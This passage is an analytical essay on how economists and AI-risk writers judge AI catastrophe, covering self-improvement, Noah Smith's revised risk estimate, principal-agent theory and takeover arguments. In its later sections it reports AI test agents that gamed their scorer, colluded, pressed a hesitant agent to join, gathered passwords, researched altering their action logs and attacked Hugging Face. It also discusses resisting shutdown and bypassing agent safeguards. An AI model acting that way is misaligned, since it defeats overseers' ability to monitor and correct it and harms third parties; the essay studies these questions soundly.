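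AI research has weak links too. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Experiments may be the scarcest input, since by one estimate 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. Good data and human judgement about what to try may also run short. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, reviews these bottlenecks, finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

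An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve very quickly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, but slowly at most other work, so GDP would hardly move. Success at breaking into computer systems is also easy to check, so a narrow acceleration could produce the danger Jones describes with little of the growth. Cunningham and colleagues add that sudden improvements would leave less time to put safeguards in place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control.

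### Six years or several decades

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model much faster economic change than Jones and Tonetti do. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years.

They allow progress in one field to help another. Better software helps design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and higher output pays for more of both. In a made-up example, a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6% is less than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, and progress accelerates.

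Jones and Tonetti model automation as a single process across the whole economy, so AI research can't run decades ahead of everything else, as it can in Davidson and colleagues' model. This difference probably explains much of the gap between six years and several decades, and it is more about the order in which AI masters tasks than about how much bottlenecks matter in general. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. Their result starts from software research that is already fully automated, so it does not contradict Cunningham's either.

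Nobody knows how strong the feedback loops would be after full automation. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimates about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration, about 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the software loop could produce dramatically better systems within months.

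### What would show that the loop had closed?

Takeoff speed is crucial for people who count on having time to correct mistakes. Hanson's argument from many small steps is the clearest case, although if all the leading companies shared a fast self-improvement loop, none would gain the lead he considers so unlikely. Speed matters less for Mowshowitz, whose argument for catastrophe doesn't require self-improvement, or for Jones, whose hacking scenario requires only one very capable model.

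The most direct test would be a randomised trial inside an AI company. The company would give some research teams the newest model and others an older one, with equal staff and computing power, and compare how much each group improved its algorithms. A gain of more than about 15% for each point on the index would suggest that the loop had closed. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances AI produces.

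Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain in research effort by multiplying the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. If that number is 0.3, companies would have to spend just over half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and if it is 0.15, even spending the whole budget would fall slightly short.

No company publishes that share, but it is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to running coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have been 1% or less at the start. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. These figures show that researchers find AI useful, but neither they nor counts of lines of code measure how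 much faster the research goes.

A shortage of computing power could provide a natural experiment to test whether AI is improving itself. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and shortages of electricity or money may slow construction further. If AI progress sped up while companies' staff, data and computing power stopped growing, self-improvement would be the most likely cause, because those inputs could not explain the change.

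## Why did Noah Smith raise his estimate of catastrophe in 2026?

Unlike Cowen and Hanson, Noah Smith has given figures for both his old view and his new one, so his change of mind is easier to measure. In 2023 he saw no plausible way for a language model to end humanity. In early 2026 he put the chance of extinction or civilisational collapse from one kind of AI at about 10%. His estimate for a hostile superintelligence, the danger Yudkowsky had warned about for years, hardly changed. Shapira questioned him about the increase on the podcast Doom Debates, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*

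### What Smith missed

In *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), Smith allowed that an autonomous AI with many functions might be able to kill everyone, even without being AGI. He was reassuring about language models because he didn't think they were that kind of AI, and he wrote that nobody knew how to make them autonomous.

Smith was still calm in December 2025, when coding agents had already been available for months. In *My thoughts on AI safety* (Smith, 2025), he wrote that he was "not very afraid" that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He compared guessing its intentions to ants guessing, five million years ago, what humans would do to their anthills. He also thought that a species too frightened to invent anything new would stagnate.

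Smith also had a positive reason to expect superintelligence to coexist with people. He argued that an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would also be smart enough to see that it would gain more from cooperation than from genocide. Smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he expected the same of smarter AI. The argument is weak because it extends a pattern among humans to something that may not share any human motives. When Smith restated it in February 2026, he also compared a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native Americans. That comparison counts against his argument, since the settlers came from the richer and more technologically advanced society.

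Smith's view of AI's capability changed first. On 13 February, in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026), he wrote that AI would overtake humans in intelligence within a couple of years, if it hadn't already, and that people would spend the rest of their lives "sleeping next to a tiger". He was struck by how quickly agents were learning to work through long tasks without help.

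Readers asked what had changed his mind, and Smith replied a few days later in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He admitted that his gloom came partly from a bad mood, because his pet rabbit had been ill. He had always expected something smarter to replace humanity eventually, and that prospect didn't terrify him. But he had become much more worried that AI would kill people.

In 2023 Smith had overlooked that computer code is a language. A model can learn code the way it learns English, and in one respect more easily, since a computer can check whether code works. A model that writes and runs code can do things, not just talk about them. Smith pointed out that this took technical advances nobody had made in early 2023, but he still called his oversight "a big miss".

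Smith told Shapira about a second surprise. He had assumed that as AI became more powerful and autonomous, it would start to ignore orders, and that people would notice and restrict it. Instead, the agents of early 2026 mostly kept to the goals people gave them, even over long tasks.

### His leading fear

Smith ranked a robot uprising low among his immediate worries. An AI would have to run mines, chip factories and robot factories to survive without people, and he expected it to depend on human labor for years.

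Smith had also become more worried about a failure of farm software. Nearly every tractor and harvester in rich countries runs on software, and he expected AI to write all of it before long. If the software stopped working, through sabotage or accident, too few programmers might be left to repair it. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which developers who learned a new programming tool with AI's help scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who coded by hand. He ranked this danger below the first on his list because no company has a monopoly on AI, so people could probably use another AI system to fix the damage.

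Smith's greatest fear was that someone would deliberately use AI to start a pandemic. In his scenario, a person who wants to kill as many people as possible gets around an AI agent's safeguards and has it do most of the work. In 2023 he had thought a chatbot would help such a person little more than a search engine would. But unlike a search engine, an agent that carries out the steps itself also makes up for a person's lack of skill and patience.

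Smith's evidence that this is becoming possible is suggestive. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Smith also expected competition to push laboratories toward full automation. But the test measures answers to questions, and laboratory work has other obstacles. Smith's own rule is that people stop being involved where data is plentiful, results are easy to verify and nothing physical slows the work, and biology does not yet meet the last condition. He consulted GPT-5.2 for the post, and its answer was that AI does not yet remove the need for experiments, and that the chance of a catastrophic outbreak through one compromised laboratory was "still low, but not negligible".

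### Ten per cent of what?

The figures Smith gave Shapira cover different outcomes and different kinds of AI.

| Outcome | Late 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, mainly from superintelligence | 0.1% | Barely changed |
| Civilisational collapse, mainly from superintelligence | Perhaps 1% | Barely changed |
| Extinction or collapse caused by powerful but obedient AI | No separate estimate | About 10% |
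| Collapse from which humanity never recovers | No estimate | Declined to give one |

Smith's 0.1% estimate was for extinction alone, while his 10% estimate also includes a collapse with survivors, so the two numbers don't show a hundredfold rise in the same risk. Smith agreed with Shapira that the rise was tenfold, which fits his earlier 1% estimate for collapse. However, he gave that 1% retrospectively in the second interview, with a "maybe", as what he would have said before.

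Smith expected some people to survive the catastrophe he had in mind, but he didn't know whether they could rebuild. When Shapira suggested a 5% chance of permanent doom, Smith replied that he couldn't give a useful number. His 10% P(doom) is therefore an estimate for AI catastrophe, and the existential risk within it could be much smaller. He gave no time frame for the 10%, though he said he now had a clearer idea of what AI would be like over roughly the next twenty years.

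Shapira then asked what figure he would have given a year earlier, and Smith said probably about 10%. Shapira pointed out that this seemed to mean his estimate hadn't risen. Smith explained that he meant the figure he would have given if someone had shown him, a year earlier, what agents would be like. On this account, he judged the danger the same way as before, but the facts had changed. But he also agreed that focusing on Yudkowsky's scenarios had kept him from thinking about more likely ones. To that extent, his old figure was low because he had overlooked those other scenarios, and he could have corrected it in 2025 without new evidence.

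To reach the 10%, Smith questioned the best AI models available, which started at 1.5%. He then "badgered" them, as he put it, raising one consideration after another to push their estimates up, until they reached 10% and would go no higher. Chatbots often give in to a persistent user, so the 10% mostly reflects how far the models would yield to pressure. If he had pressed equally hard in the other direction, they might have ended well below 1.5%. Smith took some comfort in the idea that AI models would be reluctant to tell people that AI will kill them, which would make their estimates too low. That may be true, but it doesn't correct for the effect of his badgering.

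He also recalled a 2023 study in which estimates by people in the AI field clustered around zero and around 10%, and concluded that society should act as if the second group was right. That is a sensible rule for taking precautions, but it isn't an estimate of the risk. Someone who thought each group equally likely to be right would put the risk at 5%.

Forecasts of this kind may also be about a different danger from the one Smith is estimating. In September he cited a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which he described as about superintelligence causing extinction or something similarly bad. Smith thinks that outcome is unlikely, so the researchers' figures can't support his own estimate of the risk from deliberate misuse.

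Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) recommends examining the actual routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind numbers that look precise. Smith's estimate can be examined this way because he named two things that would lower it: proof that such a pathogen is very hard to engineer, and proof that an agent's safeguards are very hard to bypass. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI can ever do the biological work, a 50% chance that someone then gets past the safeguards and tries, and a 40% chance that society's defences fail. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of catastrophe. If biologists convinced Smith that the first figure should be 5%, the total would fall to 1%, his original estimate.

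So the 10% deserves little weight as a measurement, but it does show that Smith no longer considers the risk negligible. He told Shapira, whose own P(doom) is about 50%, that the gap between their estimates made no meaningful difference to the direction policy should take. He now thought people weren't scared enough, whereas a couple of years earlier he would have said they were about as scared as they should be.

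### Genies and gods

Smith explained the new danger by dividing AI into three stages, "chatbot, genie, God". A genie is extremely intelligent and can work alone for a long time, but it takes its goals from whoever commands it, while a god has its own will and stable aims. He had expected great power and independent aims to arrive at about the same time, but AI agents led him to think that the power would probably come first. He thought Jones meant almost the same thing in saying that AI's harms may arrive before its greatest benefits.

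"A genie is more dangerous than a god," Smith said. In his view, a god has little reason to kill people, while a genie will serve any of the billions of people alive, and a few of those want mass murder. The risk grows with the number of users. If, to use made-up numbers, one user in 100 million would try to cause a catastrophe in a given year, a billion users would make about ten attempts a year. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts would then let one through every ten years on average. One success need not end civilisation, but alignment in the usual sense gives no protection here, because the danger comes from an agent doing exactly what its user intends.

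The comparison with a god depends on the weak argument for coexistence. Someone who rejects that argument can accept everything Smith says about genies and add that risk to the danger from superintelligence, which makes the total risk higher than either estimate alone. The division is also less clear in Smith's second most likely scenario, where an agent causes a pandemic because it misreads an instruction. That agent has no will of its own, but it is still misaligned because it does something its user never wanted.

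### Do straying agents make people safer?

Smith told Shapira that his estimate falls when he sees agents go off course, though he knew this would sound odd. He reasoned that an agent that doesn't reliably obey is a worse weapon and might even refuse a terrible order, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report what turned out to be a false nuclear alarm. He also argued that small disasters warn society before a large one, and said American authorities began to watch fertiliser sales closely only after the Oklahoma City bombing.

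The claim that straying agents are reassuring is at least consistent with Smith's change of mind, since it implies that obedient agents are a cause for worry. He raised his estimate because agents turned out to be more obedient than he had expected.

His first reason is weaker than it looks, because he also said that "you can be sloppy and still kill the world". If a careless agent can still cause a catastrophe, ordinary unreliability offers only modest protection. Refusal would help, but an agent can stray in many ways that have nothing to do with conscience.

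The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a better test of the second reason. It did serve as a warning, since Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited it in September when he called for slower AI progress, and it had already changed Gans's mind. But Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. The attack became a warning because Hugging Face was able to detect and report it, and a future victim may be less observant.

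Smith counts the precautions that follow an incident but leaves out that the incident is also evidence that agents are more dangerous than people thought. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, with 8 points for deliberate misuse and 2 points for agents acting on their own. After an incident, new precautions cut both by a quarter, to 6 and 1.5. If the incident also makes her think that agents are twice as likely to stray catastrophically, the second figure becomes 3 and her total falls to 9%. If she thinks they are three times as likely to, it becomes 4.5 and her total rises to 10.5%.

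Warnings also help only if smaller incidents come before larger ones. That may happen with hacking, where many small attacks can precede a large one. But the first successful attack with an engineered pathogen might already be enormous, and an AI agent obeying a careful terrorist would give no sign beforehand. Smith made nearly the same point in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, written around March. He thought an attack using AI agents was "extremely likely" and expected institutions to take the threat seriously only afterwards, but he feared that agents were improving so fast that the first attack could kill millions.

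Smith may be too pessimistic about institutions acting in advance. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that the United States had a national policy for nucleic acid screening, which means checking orders of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences. The policy came before any pandemic designed with AI, but after Covid and a summer of hacking incidents, which fits Smith's milder claim that people act on dangers that differ only slightly from those they have already seen.

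### Closer to Yudkowsky?

Smith gave the AI-risk writers no credit for his change of mind. Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for seeing progress toward agents in 2023. Smith answered that Yudkowsky had made the danger worse, because officials in Washington now associated AI safety with far-fetched talk of superintelligence. He advised Shapira to frighten them about bioterrorism first. This may be good political advice, but it doesn't answer Shapira's question about prediction. Mowshowitz had argued in 2023 that people would turn passive models into agents, a step that Smith missed.

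Over the following months, Smith moved somewhat closer to them. In September, he wrote in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that a swarm of rogue agents might release a pathogen, without any human asking for it, just to cheat on a test. In that scenario, AI kills people as a means to an unrelated goal, which is the core of Yudkowsky's argument. Smith also answered sceptics who ask how superintelligence could kill anyone by pointing to bioweapons, and thought "pacing" AI development would probably help.

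Many biologists replied that designing such a pathogen is too hard without far better data. Smith urged readers not to listen, arguing that experts assume whatever is hard for humans is hard in general. He noted that AI had mastered language where human researchers had failed, even though they had all the text on the internet. But the biologists' complaint is that no data equivalent to that text exists for living things.

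Smith has better evidence in *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), published on 4 December. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that AI would match a top team of virologists on troubleshooting tests in 2030, but it had already done so by April 2025. In October 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that AI would probably need until 2050 to settle the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem, and AI settled it within weeks. These cases justify wide error bars around the biologists' forecasts. They don't show that the biologists are wrong, because checking a pathogen requires experiments, while a computer can check a proof.

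In his introduction to that post, Smith called AI biosecurity the "most pressing and important issue facing our species". He argued that defences have to match what AI will be able to do by the time those defences are ready. He has not given a new percentage since the interview, so it is unclear whether his estimate rose again.

Smith now shares Yudkowsky's alarm and some of his preferred policy, but not his central picture. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), from 20 November, he wrote that he was increasingly sceptical that runaway self-improvement was the right subject for the safety debate. The rogue swarm he describes is close to Yudkowsky's mechanism, but his main fear is still that a person will use an obedient machine to commit murder. Proof that superintelligence would be friendly would do almost nothing to reduce that fear.

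## Do the sides disagree about what AI agents are?

Smith's genie gets its goals from whoever commands it. Most economists in this debate picture AI agents as workers or firms that somebody hires. Workers have their own interests, but contracts, courts, competitors and the wish to keep a job usually restrain them. People who expect catastrophe picture a system with goals that came from training, so nobody fully knows what the goals are and no contract is sure to bind the system.

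### The hired worker

In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for someone else, the principal. A principal–agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent does. The principal then gets less than he wanted, and the agent can collect agency rents, which are earnings above what the job would have to pay if the principal could see everything.

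The usual remedy is to make misconduct a bad bet. Suppose a bookkeeper could steal a sum S, her firm would catch her with probability p, and getting caught would cost her L. If she cares only about money, she stays honest when

p × L ≥ (1 − p) × S

If an employee could steal $100,000 with a 20% chance of getting caught, her loss if caught, L, has to be at least $400,000 to deter her. Lost wages, a ruined reputation and prison may well add up to that. The firm can also raise L by paying her more than she could earn elsewhere, and this extra pay is an agency rent.

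In 2019 Hanson used this body of theory against the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a slow catastrophe. In Christiano's scenario, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, and society drifts away from what people actually want. Systems that seek influence become entrenched, and people eventually lose control. Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, that this was a principal–agent problem, and that economists had never found such problems to get worse with smarter agents, all else equal. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce only modest rents and failures.

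Hanson expected losses from AI agents to grow roughly in line with the benefits. If a firm makes $10 million and loses 5% of it to its agents' misconduct, doubling the business raises the loss from $0.5 million to $1 million, but the firm keeps $19 million instead of $9.5 million. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would on average do worse with cleverer advisers, and thought that anyone who believes AI is different should have to show why.

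Christiano replied that he hadn't been describing an agency problem. Hanson told AI Impacts that the reply baffled him, and that Christiano had said he was worried about the redistribution of wealth. They may have had different stages in mind. Hanson's theory covers a relationship in which the principal can still hire, pay and dismiss the agent, while Christiano's scenario ends with people losing that ability.

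Lawyers and other researchers have since applied the same theory to the AI agents now on the market. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) draws on the economics of principal–agent problems and the common law of agency, which he considers robust frameworks for many of the challenges these agents pose. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the theory to scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. It argues that mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for self-interested participants, already provides names for the varieties of scheming and ways to reduce them.

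### Goals that come from training

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers so that answers which score well become more likely. The model ends up with whatever tendencies happened to score well, rather than a goal its developers wrote into it. A model that learned to solve problems and one that learned to satisfy the grader score the same until the grader makes a mistake.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the rewards developers use in training to employment contracts, since neither can cover every situation. As a result, "we cannot be sure what [AI agents] are optimizing". This is a problem for mechanism design. An auctioneer doesn't know how much each bidder would pay, but she knows they would all rather pay less and can design the rules accordingly. Nobody has equally reliable knowledge of an AI agent's goals.

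A small experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), which a reader cited in a comment on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post, shows the difference. In a simple online shopping task, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for. An ordinary employee's behaviour depends on what the boss can see. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in what the person could see, while GPT-4, the more capable model, stuck more rigidly to what it had learned in training. Both models are old now, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

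The risk writers' argument from instrumental convergence applies to shutdown as well as to resources. An agent that will probably achieve its goal if it keeps running, but will certainly fail if someone switches it off, has a reason to prevent shutdown, whether the goal is to cure cancer or pass a test.

| | Hired worker | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Roughly known: pay, an easy life, a good name | By-products of training, only partly known |
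| Bargaining power | Limited, because the employer can hire someone else | Grows with ability and may exceed the employer's |
| Punishment | Dismissal, fines and prison deter | Deters only if the system's goal depends on something people can take away |
| Other AIs | Competitors and inspectors | Possible allies, and perhaps copies |

### Where the comparison with a worker fails

Hanson's claim depends heavily on the words "all else equal". Intelligence doesn't appear in the bookkeeper's formula, so a cleverer thief facing the same S, p and L is no harder to deter. But a cleverer thief may find more to steal, which raises S, or hide it better, which lowers p. Hanson himself lists hidden actions, agents who are hard to replace and agents who coordinate easily among the things that make agency problems harder. He can be right about the literature even if advanced AI makes all of these worse.

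He could reply that the firm can hire clever auditors too. That works when the auditors are people, because they have different blind spots and don't fully trust one another. Suppose each auditor has a 50% chance of spotting a false entry. If ten auditors make mistakes independently, they will all miss it about 1 time in 1,000, but ten copies of one AI model with the same blind spot will all miss it half the time. Even a 10% chance that all ten share a blind spot raises the risk of missing the entry from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

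Collusion has a similar effect. If some of the auditors cooperate with the bookkeeper, and her chance of getting caught falls from 20% to 10%, the penalty needed to keep her honest rises from $400,000 to $900,000.

An AI agent may also have nothing to lose. It has no savings or family, a court can't imprison it, and its run ends when the task does. If L is zero, the formula holds only when detection is certain.

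Cowen has seen this problem. At a Harvard event in April 2026, he called for laws requiring owners to register AI agents and be able to turn them off, according to Harvard Gazette's *Got personal financial, medical data you’d like to keep private?* (2026). Ideally, he said, each agent would also have to hold a minimum amount of capital, as banks do. Under the formula, an agent that could do $1 million of damage for its own benefit, with a 20% chance of getting caught, would need roughly $4 million. But the money would belong to an owner, so the rule would mainly encourage owners to supervise their agents. It would not deter an agent that doesn't care about the money. Cowen also expected "anonymous AI agents" that nobody owns or can trace, and he called governing them a big challenge.

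Making AI agents legal persons, as companies are, would not solve this either. In a paper whose abstract Marginal Revolution posted, Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In every case, the law has acted through human officeholders it could locate. It cannot reach an agent that has no such human behind it, whatever the agent's legal status.

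Principal–agent theory also usually assumes that someone will enforce the contract. The English king Edward V was twelve, the same age as the child in Hanson's example, when he came to the throne in 1483. His uncle Richard, an able administrator, became his protector and took the crown within three months. Richard was powerful enough to ensure that no court objected, and Edward was never seen again. A single case can't refute a claim about averages, but this one shows that the worst outcome can be far worse than a large agency rent.

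Readers made related points in the comments on *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, a reply to Hanson. They suggested that smarter agents might make outcomes more variable, with bigger successes and more damaging failures. They also suggested that if economists have never found smarter agents to be more of a problem, that may be because nobody has modelled the question. Suppose a brilliant guardian doubles the child's fortune 99 times out of 100 and takes everything the other time. On average the fortune nearly doubles, which supports Hanson. But the average is a poor guide if the guardian might take everyone's life.

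*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examined Hanson's argument in detail and concluded that economists have studied situations too different from the ones risk writers fear for their findings to transfer easily. That conclusion is fair and applies to both sides, because the literature neither shows that a smarter AI agent would be safe nor gives risk writers a model of disaster.

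### Successors or usurpers

Hanson also has an answer for people who expect AIs to take over. In the 2019 post he accepted that AIs which earn wages could save, invest and eventually own most of the world's capital. He regards AIs as humanity's descendants, which people make and which learn from human culture. Each generation takes over the world from its ancestors and differs from them, often in ways that would have shocked them. On this view, AIs becoming richer and more powerful than people, and wanting different things, is not in itself a catastrophe.

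Hanson expects ordinary people to be comfortable living alongside AIs that are faster than they are and culturally distant from them. In passages quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicts that some AI-run ventures will suffer the equivalent of a coup, but that people as a whole will do fine as long as each venture is a small part of the economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that he is describing a world with superhuman AI in which nobody has slaughtered the humans, so if that world ever exists, the people who predicted doom will already have been wrong.

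The descendants view combines a prediction that people will live well alongside AI with a value judgement that AIs are worthy heirs. Evidence about AI agents can change the prediction but can't settle the value judgement, because two people could agree that AI will peacefully replace humanity over several centuries and still disagree about whether that is a tragedy. The comparison with a family is also weak because children normally inherit from parents who die of old age, whereas the risk writers fear that AI would kill people who would otherwise have lived.

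### A thousand agents keep the books

At a hypothetical company, 1,000 AI agents pay the suppliers, record the payments and check one another's work. Their developer trained them to produce accounts that pass an audit.

If the agents are like hired workers, problems appear early and are small and varied. One agent skips a check to save time, and another approves a padded invoice. An auditing agent from a rival developer notices, and the company demands compensation or changes supplier. Losses might be a few per cent a year. Occasionally a company suffers something worse, the equivalent of a coup, but its competitors carry on.

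If the agents are trained systems with unknown goals, the accounts may look better every year. Both honest and well-faked books pass the audit, so training may have taught the agents to pass by any means that works. Agents that are copies of one another have no obvious reason to object to the faking. The problem becomes visible only when the agents find a surer way to get what they were trained for, such as taking control of the audit. In Christiano's version, "an automated corporation may just take the money and run". If thousands of companies use the same model, they may all fail in the same week, and competition can't help if the competitors have failed too.

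Both views may predict clean accounts for years, but they differ on what would happen if the company added AI auditors or used smarter agents. Hanson would expect more auditors to reduce the losses and smarter agents to raise profits by more than they raise theft. The risk writers would expect extra copies to add little protection, and smarter agents to make the books look cleaner and the eventual failure larger. A company could test this by giving some of its agents a chance to cheat unseen and recording whether the others report it, and OpenAI accidentally ran something close to that test in July 2026.

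### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

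Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They had already found the answers by cheating but believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning shows they knew the attack was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer didn't make the check they feared, so the attack was unnecessary.

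Risk writers can cite much about the attack as evidence for their view. No human ordered it. The agents pursued a good score, which training rewards, instead of what their developers intended. Some stopped their own tasks to gather access and passwords that might be useful to the group, much as the theory about resources predicts. They also researched ways to alter the records of their actions. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

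An economist could describe the same events as bad management. OpenAI rewarded a measured result, gave the agents no good way out of impossible tasks and failed to supervise them. Companies that pay staff according to a single number also get cheating. The agents organised themselves like a firm, with coordinators, specialists and recruiters, and offered their skills in exchange for help. They also got in each other's way, and one complained on the message board that another had ignored requests to pause. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Nothing in these accounts suggests a plan to take over anything larger than the test, and the damage was limited, as Hanson would expect of early failures.

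Both views predict cheating on a badly designed test, so the cheating doesn't favour either. The behaviour of the other agents is more informative. If AIs kept one another in check, some of the agents that came across the plot should have refused or tried to stop it. But of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it recognised that the action was unauthorised, and another agent then posted "GO" and gave it six minutes.

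This is strong evidence against relying on copies to police each other, but much weaker evidence about competition between different companies' AIs, which Hanson relies on. Greenblatt estimated that a single internal OpenAI model accounted for nearly all the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Both are OpenAI models, so the attack didn't show whether agents from Google or Anthropic would have joined it or reported it.

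The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves doesn't fit either picture well. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*, by Ethan Mollick, explains that each agent had a limited budget of text and stopped running when it had used it up. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but give the others information. A self-interested worker would have wanted something in return. The simplest version of the risk argument, in which every AI tries to preserve itself, doesn't predict this behavior either, but a more careful version does, because an agent whose goal is the group's success has no reason to keep running once stopping would help the group more.

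Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found this the scariest part and wrote in Import AI (2026) that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". A group whose members are willing to fail for one another's sake is hard to divide with rewards or threats, the main tools in principal–agent theory.

### Whose mind would it change?

Hanson's prediction that people will do fine depends on what AI agents are like. If agents from rival companies turned out to collude with each other as readily as OpenAI's did, competition would protect people much less than he expects. Reliable evidence that separately trained AIs report one another, even when they could gain by staying quiet, would weaken the risk writers' case that loss of control is the default. Smith's position hardly depends on this, because his main fear is an agent that does exactly what its user wants.

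Neither Hanson nor Cowen seems to have commented publicly on the incident. Cowen interviewed Acemoglu for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026) on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and six days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. It is unclear what Acemoglu thought of the incident. Gans gave the fullest response of the economists who took part in the debate. He had previously doubted stories about AIs that wipe out humanity while pursuing some simple goal. He thought that creating and sharing knowledge was the most human thing the agents did, and he was far more troubled by the ones that gave up their own results. He described OpenAI's supervision as "trust with no verification".

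The incident also exposed a gap in what Cowen had proposed in April. Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping* asked who would be liable when AI agents do real damage. Here the answer was fairly easy, because OpenAI owned the agents, ran them on its own systems, could switch them off and had ample money to pay for the harm. But it didn't stop them in time. By its own account, its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and a day later it connected the activity to Hugging Face and told the company. By then, a week had passed since the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. (In Singal's version, Hugging Face was the one that told OpenAI.)

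## Do the sides disagree about what counts as evidence?

In 2023 Cowen asked for a model of extinction by AI with assumptions that anyone could inspect and predictions that researchers could test against data. Economists have since published several formal models of the risk, some in peer-reviewed journals. These meet his request for open assumptions, because readers can change any they dislike and recalculate. But Cowen gave Covid as one of his examples, and epidemic models calculate how many people will die from how fast a virus spreads and how often it kills. Jones's models take the chance of death as an input instead of calculating it.

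To choose a figure for the risk in 2025, Jones cited warnings from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, and a survey of AI researchers. He settled on 1%, though the survey's medians were 5% and 10%. He also asked how people would feel if they learned that an alien spaceship near Saturn was on its way to Earth, almost the same image that Alexander had used against Cowen in 2023. Jones claimed only that the experts' worries and the spaceship comparison were reasons to study the risk. They are fair reasons, but Cowen had asked for a different kind of evidence.

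Growiec and Prettner come closest to deriving the chance of a takeover, since they split doom into four probabilities and multiply them. But their formula is true by definition, so no observation could refute it, and somebody still has to supply the four numbers. The formula is most useful for showing where economists disagree. Acemoglu doubts the first step, that AI will do everything better than people, at least within the next decade. Hanson accepts that AI will eventually run the world but doubts the later steps, in which its goals turn out to be deadly.

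A model that derived the probability of catastrophe would need a mechanism. One possible mechanism is that an AI would seize control if the expected gain outweighed the expected punishment, just as a bookkeeper might steal under the same condition. To calculate a probability from this, an economist would have to know what AI systems want and how often they could succeed, and nobody knows either. But a company can test the idea on a small scale by varying the chance of detection and counting how often its AI agents cheat.

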